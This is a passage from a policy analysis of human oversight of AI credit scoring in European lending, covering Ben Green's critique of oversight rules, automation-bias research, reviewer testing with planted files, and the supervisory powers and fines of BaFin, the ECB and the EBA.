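Interviews can show how work is organised, but not whether the decisions were good. The researchers stress that they saw only a small part of the industry. They chose interviewees with long experience, who are likely to value experience, and one adviser supplied many of the examples. Nobody checked whether the couple on parental leave repaid the mortgage. HIIG's English summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), calls human judgement "indispensable", but 13 interviews cannot establish that.

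### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

After reviewing 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Green argued in 2022 that laws requiring such oversight may do more harm than good. The policies depend on people being able to detect and correct bad recommendations, but the experiments suggest that people mostly cannot.

Green argues that human oversight rules are worse than useless because they make faulty systems easier to adopt. An agency that wants to buy a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by saying that a person will have the final say. When the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who did not choose the system and may have had no realistic chance of catching the mistake.

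Green proposes that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the task and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Under this proposal, the public could then examine the justification and approve or reject it.

He was writing about governments, but part of his argument applies to European lenders. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person has real influence on the decision, however often that person is wrong. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had full authority and saw all the data, but still chose no better than chance.

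This objection applies less to the AI Act, because a credit-scoring system with a human reviewer must still meet the Act's other requirements. But Article 14 does not specify what share of errors the reviewer must catch, and Green would ask for evidence of that share.

His point about blame is weaker in finance, at least when supervisors impose penalties. After the Citigroup trader's mistaken order, they fined the firms for poor controls, as described earlier. A bank may still blame the officer who approved a loan that went bad, because the override record names him but probably not the manager who gave him 20 minutes to decide.

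In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The Supervisor shares some of Green's scepticism and considers many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems too optimistic. But it looks for ways to make oversight work, whereas Green thinks the rules need a different foundation.

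### Errors outside the data, and the right to a hearing

The best reply to Green is that most of the discouraging experiments leave out the purpose of a human reviewer, which is to consider information the model doesn't have. If the credit agency has recorded a bill that Anna never owed, improving the model won't reveal the error, because the model treats the record as correct, but a reviewer can read the phone company's letter. The case of the man with the severance payment is similar, because the form had no field for the missing fact, which lay in the future.

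This reply works much better for some reviews than for others. An officer who routinely checks the model's results using the same data is in the same position as the experimental subjects, and there is little reason to expect him to do better. An officer who reviews a refusal because the applicant has sent in a document has new evidence. Green's criticism therefore applies most to routine approval and least to the review that borrowers can request under the Consumer Credit Directive.

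Even there, the benefit depends on whether people know they can complain and can explain what went wrong. In Munich, a confident applicant who speaks good German will probably benefit more from a review than a recent immigrant whose file has the same mistake. A lender that corrects errors only when customers complain could therefore make more accurate decisions overall but treat its customers less equally.

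Another argument for human review does not depend on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. A person refused a loan may reasonably want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the decision, even if it does not change.

A lender that offers human review mainly out of respect for its customers still has to find out whether its reviewers correct errors, because a review has value only if it could change the decision. If reviewers always agree with the model, applicants collect documents for nothing, and the lender's courtesy may discourage them from going to court.

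### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is rather weak. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, all participants who received AI advice also saw how the AI had graded the applicants' characteristics. They still made little use of the advice and did not notice that one version of the AI was less fair than the other. Because no group received the advice without explanations, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped a little. Green and Chen compared advice with and without explanations in 2019 and found that explanations did not help participants learn when to trust the model.

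Lenders must still give customers an explanation, and a loan officer needs one to avoid counting a fact that the score already includes. But listing the reasons for a score does not necessarily help the officer catch more errors, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a provisional decision looks like a more promising way to reduce automation bias. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by having them decide first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations. They liked the most effective designs least, so bank staff would probably complain about them.

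The same measure could backfire with people who already distrust the model. An officer who has written down "approve" may stick to that decision despite a valid warning. The bankers who followed good advice about half the time might follow it even less, because the measure could make them more confident in their own judgement.

Hiding the score also helps a lender tell these problems apart, because it then has the officer's first answer, the model's answer and the officer's final answer for each file. An officer who often gives up a correct first answer to agree with the model has automation bias. If he often keeps a wrong answer after seeing the model's correct one, he relies on the model too little, and the lender should show him how often the model was right in such cases.

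To do this, the lender must know the correct answers, which it does for test files with planted errors. Mixing these files with real ones also helps keep reviewers alert, because people tend to overlook things they seldom see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

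That was a visual search task, and none of the lending studies described here used planted files. A lender would also need many of them to measure one officer's detection rate precisely. If an officer finds the error in 10 of 20 planted files, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. If the officer finds it in 100 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 43% to 57%. The lender could reach that precision sooner by pooling its officers' results, but it then wouldn't know which officers need training.

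Some of the planted files need to contain no errors. Otherwise, an officer who overturned every decision would get a perfect score, and the lender would not learn how many correct decisions the officer overturns.

None of these studies randomly varied the time reviewers had for each case, so they don't directly test whether more time improves decisions. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, when they were probably tired, but the effect was small. The difficulty of the case mattered more, for example when the officer did not know the borrower's industry. A lender with money for only one change might do better to assign applications to officers who know the applicant's industry than to allow more time for every case.

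Evidence for giving reviewers feedback on outcomes is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals asked for it because they could not tell whether they or the AI had been right. But the participants who received feedback in Green and Chen's study did not learn when to rely on the model. In lending, feedback is also slow, and lenders get none on the applicants they refuse.

Linking feedback to officers' own evaluations may have more effect. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the default rate of officers' loans explicitly when assessing their work. Afterwards, officers got more value from what they learned about borrowers, and personal connections did less damage to their decisions. Pressure from colleagues' approval figures was no less harmful, and fatigue and difficult cases did more damage, perhaps because the new policy made the work more demanding. There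 was no comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of these results.

Some evidence from hiring supports training people against bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. Most of the bias remained, and nobody knows how long the effect would last in a credit department.

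A lender could try several of these measures without much risk by introducing them for a randomly chosen half of its officers. For example, it could hide the score from one of two teams for six months and give both the same planted files. It would learn more about its own reviewers this way than from any of the studies above.

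## How supervisors check human oversight

A supervisor usually has to judge a lender's officers from the lender's own records, whereas the lender can plant errors in the officers' files and measure how many they catch. A supervisor can also examine only a few lenders closely. Several authorities share the supervision because they enforce different laws on human oversight.

### Who enforces which law

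The AI Act relies on national "market surveillance authorities", a term from product safety law, where such authorities check goods like toys and lifts. When a bank or insurer uses high-risk AI in direct connection with a financial service, the country's financial supervisor fills this role by default. A country can choose another authority if it ensures that the two coordinate.

Germany chose BaFin to supervise AI in financial firms. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill in the Bundestag, but the German law took effect only on 29 July 2026. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists 25 kinds of firm, from banks and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. BaFin also checks AI at the large German banks that the ECB supervises. There, the ECB examines a credit model mainly as a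 risk to the bank, while BaFin will examine it as a risk to applicants.

BaFin's role covers only AI directly connected with regulated financial business. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, checks banks' recruitment software, according to a BaFin press release reproduced by DATEV. The banks had wanted one authority, and their associations' joint body, Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, asked for existing financial supervisors to do the monitoring in its German lobbying register entry, *Sachgerechte Einführung eines nationalen Durchführungsgesetzes zur KI-Verordnung* (2025). In its comments on the draft law, it pointed out that banks use high-risk AI mainly for credit checks and personnel, so different authorities supervise their two main uses.

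Credit agencies are not among the 25 kinds of firm. The Bundesnetzagentur therefore presumably supervises Schufa's scoring system, even when a bank that BaFin supervises refuses people because of the score.

The SAFE Finance Blog, published by a research institute in Frankfurt, welcomes BaFin's new role but argues that EU law requires an independent authority. The finance ministry oversees BaFin. A ministry worried about a weak bank's profits might not welcome an order to switch off the bank's lending software.

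In August 2026, Sweden was still deciding which authorities would supervise AI. Realtid's business news report *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* describes a government inquiry's proposal to put the post and telecoms authority in charge overall. The financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, would share responsibility for high-risk AI with the data protection authority. Finansinspektionen supported its part of the plan, and the government had proposed extra money for it.

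Data protection authorities continue to enforce Article 22 of the GDPR. The German law requires BaFin to involve them when a case falls within their remit, and allows the authorities to exchange personal data and trade secrets where strictly necessary. These exchanges should help with credit scoring, since one authority may already hold the formula that another needs.

If Anna thinks her lender has broken the AI Act, she can complain to a central office at the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes the case to BaFin and tells her it has done so. She would report a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR to the data protection authority. Neither complaint replaces the review she can demand from the lender.

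### Powers and fines

BaFin can demand documents, enter a lender's premises during business hours, and order the lender to correct a system or take it out of service. It can carry out some inspections remotely through a software interface and bring in outside technicians. The AI Act also gives it access to training data and, if other checks are insufficient, to the source code of a high-risk system.

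A lender that objects to one of these orders or sues BaFin over it must still comply in the meantime, so it needs a contingency plan for its credit model even if it expects to win in court.

The maximum fines for a German lender depend on which rule it breaks.

| Breach | Authority | Maximum fine | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate human oversight of a high-risk system (AI Act) | BaFin | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | From 2 December 2027 |
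| Missing impact assessment, or no explanation under Article 86 (AI Act) | BaFin | €50,000 | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
| Prohibited AI practice (AI Act) | BaFin | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Now |
| Unlawful automated decision (GDPR) | Data protection authority | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Now |
| Breach of the CRR's model rules by a large bank | ECB | 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit from the breach | Now |

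For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act applies the lower of its two figures instead of the higher.

Under the AI Act, a lender whose officers confirm every refusal without reading the file would face a fine of at most €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Act reserves its highest ceiling, €35 million or 7%, for prohibited practices. Press reports on BaFin's new role tend to give only this higher ceiling. For example, dpa's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026) presents it as the most that a firm could pay for failing to meet the Act's requirements.

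The €50,000 limit looks too low to worry a large lender. It is about a tenth of the Hamburg fine for poorly explained credit card refusals.

BaFin does not expect to fine many firms. Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms’ Use of AI* (2026) summarises an interview in which Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's work on cyber risks and technology, thought that early engagement and cooperation should make fines exceptional.

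For a large bank, the ECB's powers over its internal models may matter more than a fine. If a bank's controls on overrides are poor, the ECB can withdraw permission for the model or make the bank hold more capital. The extra capital costs the bank money every year until it fixes the problem.

### What an examiner can ask for

BaFin will review a sample of the AI applications that many firms use in particularly relevant areas. Retail Banker International quotes Obermöller: "What the AI Act mandates is not supervision; it is monitoring." For now, BaFin checks whether firms avoid prohibited practices, tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and promote AI literacy among staff. It will also check high-risk systems from December 2027.

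Banking supervisors can already ask about credit models under existing rules on model risk and overrides. BaFin plans to coordinate its AI checks closely with this ongoing supervision.

The evidence an examiner could request from a lender is spread across several laws and guidance papers. In the table below, "published" means a law or supervisory text covers the item, and "inferred" means the request does not come from such a text but would be a reasonable way to check a duty.

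| Evidence | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A list of AI systems, with their purposes and risk classes | Banks are compiling inventories to prepare for the AI Act | Inferred |
| The reasons for the chosen degree of automation | BaFin's 2021 principles tie human involvement to risk | Principle published, written justification inferred |
| A description of human oversight and of the likely harms | AI Act, Article 27 | Published, from December 2027 |
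| Training measures | BaFin's current checks on AI literacy | Published |
| Proof that each reviewer is competent to oversee the model | AI Act, Article 26 | Duty published, individual test results inferred |
| Override policy, records and later defaults | CRR and its delegated regulation, for IRB models | Published |
| Referral rates, time per file, and how often reviewers agree with the model | BaFin's rule against mere approval | Inferred |
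| A timed test of the stop function | AI Act, Article 14 | Function published, test inferred |
| Results from files with planted errors | Research on reviewers | Inferred |

The items marked "inferred" are often the most informative. Anna's lender might show an examiner a good policy, four trained officers, and a rule that officers spend 20 minutes on each referred file, which would take 500 hours a month. If the software's time stamps show that officers kept each file open for an average of 90 seconds, they spent less than 38 hours a month on the files.

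The examiner could then read a random sample of files. If officers overlooked an obvious document in 5% of cases, a sample of 50 would contain at least one such case about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). At 1%, the chance would fall to about 40%. Reading files will therefore usually reveal that review is generally careless, but will often miss a rare fault that affects a small group.

Realtid describes supervisors shifting their attention from whether a model works to whether a bank can show that someone controls the whole decision process and that people can challenge and reconstruct its decisions. An examiner can test this by taking one past loan refusal and asking which version of the model the lender used, what data the model had, which officer reviewed the file and what that officer could see. If the lender can reproduce the score but not the officer's screen, it cannot show that the officer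 had a fair chance to spot an error.

BaFin's president, Mark Branson, expects people to remain able to correct and reverse decisions, according to the press release. The examiner can ask for a demonstration of this too. For example, an officer could reopen an automatic refusal in a test system, correct a false entry and rerun the model while the examiner watches.

The supervisor could also order the lender, without warning, to halt the model as a test. The lender receives about 14 applications an hour, so if it takes two hours to find someone with the authority to halt the model, the software decides or refers about 28 more. The lender should be able to produce a list of those applications.

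Lenders will adapt to whatever examiners check. If lenders know that examiners check time stamps, they can tell officers to leave files open while doing something else. Examiners would get better evidence by bringing their own test files, some with errors and some without, because lenders could not prepare staff for those particular cases. None of the supervisory texts described here provides for such tests.

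### Two sets of rules for one reviewer

Once the AI Act's duties start, a bank with an IRB model must meet two sets of rules about the same credit officer. In 2025 the EBA compared the Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions, and dates its factsheet to 21 November.

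Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, another law firm's summary, adds that the EBA also wrote to the Commission and saw no need to issue new guidelines or revise existing ones because of the Act. The Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement similar duties in banking, payments and IT security law, though firms may have to build the Act's requirements into their existing procedures.

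The AI Act does not contradict financial law, but it lets a bank comply by following financial law only for some duties, such as monitoring. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, the EBA noted that the Act offers no such relief for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity, even where financial law already contains extensive requirements. A bank whose override policy fully meets the CRR could therefore still have to prove separately that it meets Articles 14 and 26 of the Act.

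Banks argue for relief on the grounds that existing financial rules already cover AI. Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft asked Germany to keep the new law consistent with those rules and with existing supervision. If two authorities ask for the same override records in different formats, staff have to prepare them twice, which takes time they could have spent reading applications.

The European Parliament took a similar but milder position in its resolution of 25 November 2025. It sought clarity about the rules more than an exemption from them, and asked the Commission and supervisors for guidance instead of new rules. It also urged regulators to align their interpretations and cooperate better across borders, and warned about biased data, opaque models and dependence on a few providers. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission treats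 the resolution as a strong endorsement of its own approach and a call for continued vigilance on consumer protection and fundamental rights.

A consumer advocate could answer the banks that the two sets of rules protect different people. The CRR's tests measure how approved loans perform, so a bank can pass them even if its officers wrongly refuse hundreds of applicants. If compliance with the CRR counted as compliance with Article 14, perhaps nobody would examine the errors that harm customers most.

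This seems the stronger argument about the tests, but it doesn't justify making banks document everything twice. The Commission could let banks use the same override log, training records and procedures for both laws, and require separate evidence only where the laws have different aims. For Anna's lender, the main addition would be a regular review of refusals.

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the Act relates to other EU law. The draft guidelines of May 2026 instead cover the classification of high-risk systems, and mention banking rules only where they affect classification. The Commission does not seem to have published guidelines on how a bank can combine its oversight duties. The postponement to December 2027 gives it time to do so. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks were pleased with the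 delay.

### What supervisors wanted in 2026

In a May 2026 interview published by The Business Times, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), said that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She wants these checks at numerous points, not only at the end of a long chain of AI processes. The EBA had been meeting national authorities to make sure that bank staff provide adequate oversight.

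Her colleague Alain Otaegui set a lower minimum for identity checks and fraud detection. He said that the technology to automate them fully already exists, but that banks must keep at least some "human on the loop".

These were remarks in an interview, so they aren't binding, and they don't specify how many checks a bank needs. Given the experiments on human review, a check is most useful when the reviewer can compare the program's output with independent evidence, such as the original payslip after a program has extracted the income. For Anna's lender, one check at that step and another when a customer disputes a refusal would probably be more useful than five sign-offs on the final score.

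Merkeviciute also said that more complex models need more human controls, so that the bank can explain the outcome to a regulator. EIOPA gives insurers similar advice. Both recommendations work only where staff can judge a case independently of the model. Otherwise, the bank should consider a simpler model before it hires more reviewers.

The ECB has looked more closely at how banks organise oversight. About half of the 13 banks in its 2025 workshops had introduced dedicated AI policies or committees, according to Linklaters. The ECB wanted more work on the "second and third lines of defence", meaning the risk and compliance staff who control the business and the auditors who check both groups. Some banks had appointed a chief AI officer but placed the role in the first line, which is the business that uses the models. An officer who has to promote AI may find it awkward to stop its use,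 so the ECB has good reason to insist on independent control.

The ECB found that only a few banks effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI. Poor data limits human oversight, because an officer who receives wrong data will often confirm a wrong result in good faith. The ECB plans to follow up on data quality in its existing work on banks' risk reporting. In February 2026 it also called for clear responsibility for AI-driven decisions, according to Realtid, which relies on a trade magazine's account of the statement.

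Supervisors gave much of their attention in 2026 to risks other than weak human oversight. In May, BaFin announced a new division for targeted inspections, which Reuters' *Germany’s finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid ‘substantial’ AI risks* (2026) attributes to the growing ability of AI models to find weaknesses in IT systems. Cyprus Mail reports that the EBA's autumn risk report stressed human oversight but also warned of cyberattacks, fraud, new model risks and dependence on outside providers.

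The EBA published its work programme for 2027 on 30 September 2026. EU RegCORE's *EBA Sets Its 2027 Supervisory Agenda* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists 251 planned outputs and describes a shift from designing rules to assessing how supervisors and firms carry them out. That shift would suit human oversight, where the main uncertainty is whether reviewers do what the policies describe. But the alert mentions AI mainly when discussing control of outside providers, so supervisors will probably ask a lender about its software vendor before they ask about its credit officers.

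### Fewer staff and more to check

Supervisors ask for people at several points in the process, but some large banks are planning or considering job cuts. The Business Times reported in May that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices. Standard Chartered planned to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and Nordea planned to cut as many as 1,500 jobs.

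These figures don't count how many credit reviewers will leave. HSBC was only considering its cuts, and a bank can lose thousands of data entry jobs without weakening any review. But many of the staff who check risks, investigate alerts and monitor compliance also work in middle and back offices, so supervisors should ask which departing employees do this work.

A bank that cuts the wrong jobs can weaken its human review. Anna's lender has four officers for 1,500 referrals a month, which allows 20 minutes per referral and some time for complaints and samples. If it keeps only two, they will have 280 hours a month between them, or about 11 minutes per referral, with no time left for complaints. The lender could keep to 20 minutes by referring only 840 cases, but the software would then decide the other 660 alone.

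Bank unions doubt that AI can do the work. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union, saw no correlation between Nordea's announced job cuts and what AI can do. Nordea replied that it maintains appropriate human oversight in critical processes. The union has an interest in keeping jobs and the bank in cutting costs, so Nordea's figures on referrals, review times and errors before and after the cuts would be better evidence than either statement.

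The European Banking Federation expects less drastic change. Its deputy chief executive, Sebastien de Brouwer, said labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may mean banks need to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. Bank executives have also told the EBA that they need new talent to use AI tools. Retraining could improve oversight if back-office employees who know the products become reviewers, but they would need enough authority to reject the software's output.

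### Penalties so far

No authority can yet have fined a lender for weak human oversight under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, because these duties start only in December 2027. The closest cases arose under other laws. The Hamburg and Berlin authorities fined firms for explaining refusals badly, and Austria's order against KSV1870 concerned automated scoring that broke Article 22 of the GDPR. Citigroup paid a fine for poor trading controls in a case where a person had approved the mistaken order. None of these authorities punished a lender because its reviewers missed a credit model's errors.

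Banking supervisors may already have criticised failures of human oversight in private. They usually send inspection findings to the bank but don't publish them, and they can require improvements without imposing a fine. A low number of public penalties is therefore weak evidence that human oversight works, or that supervisors have ignored it.
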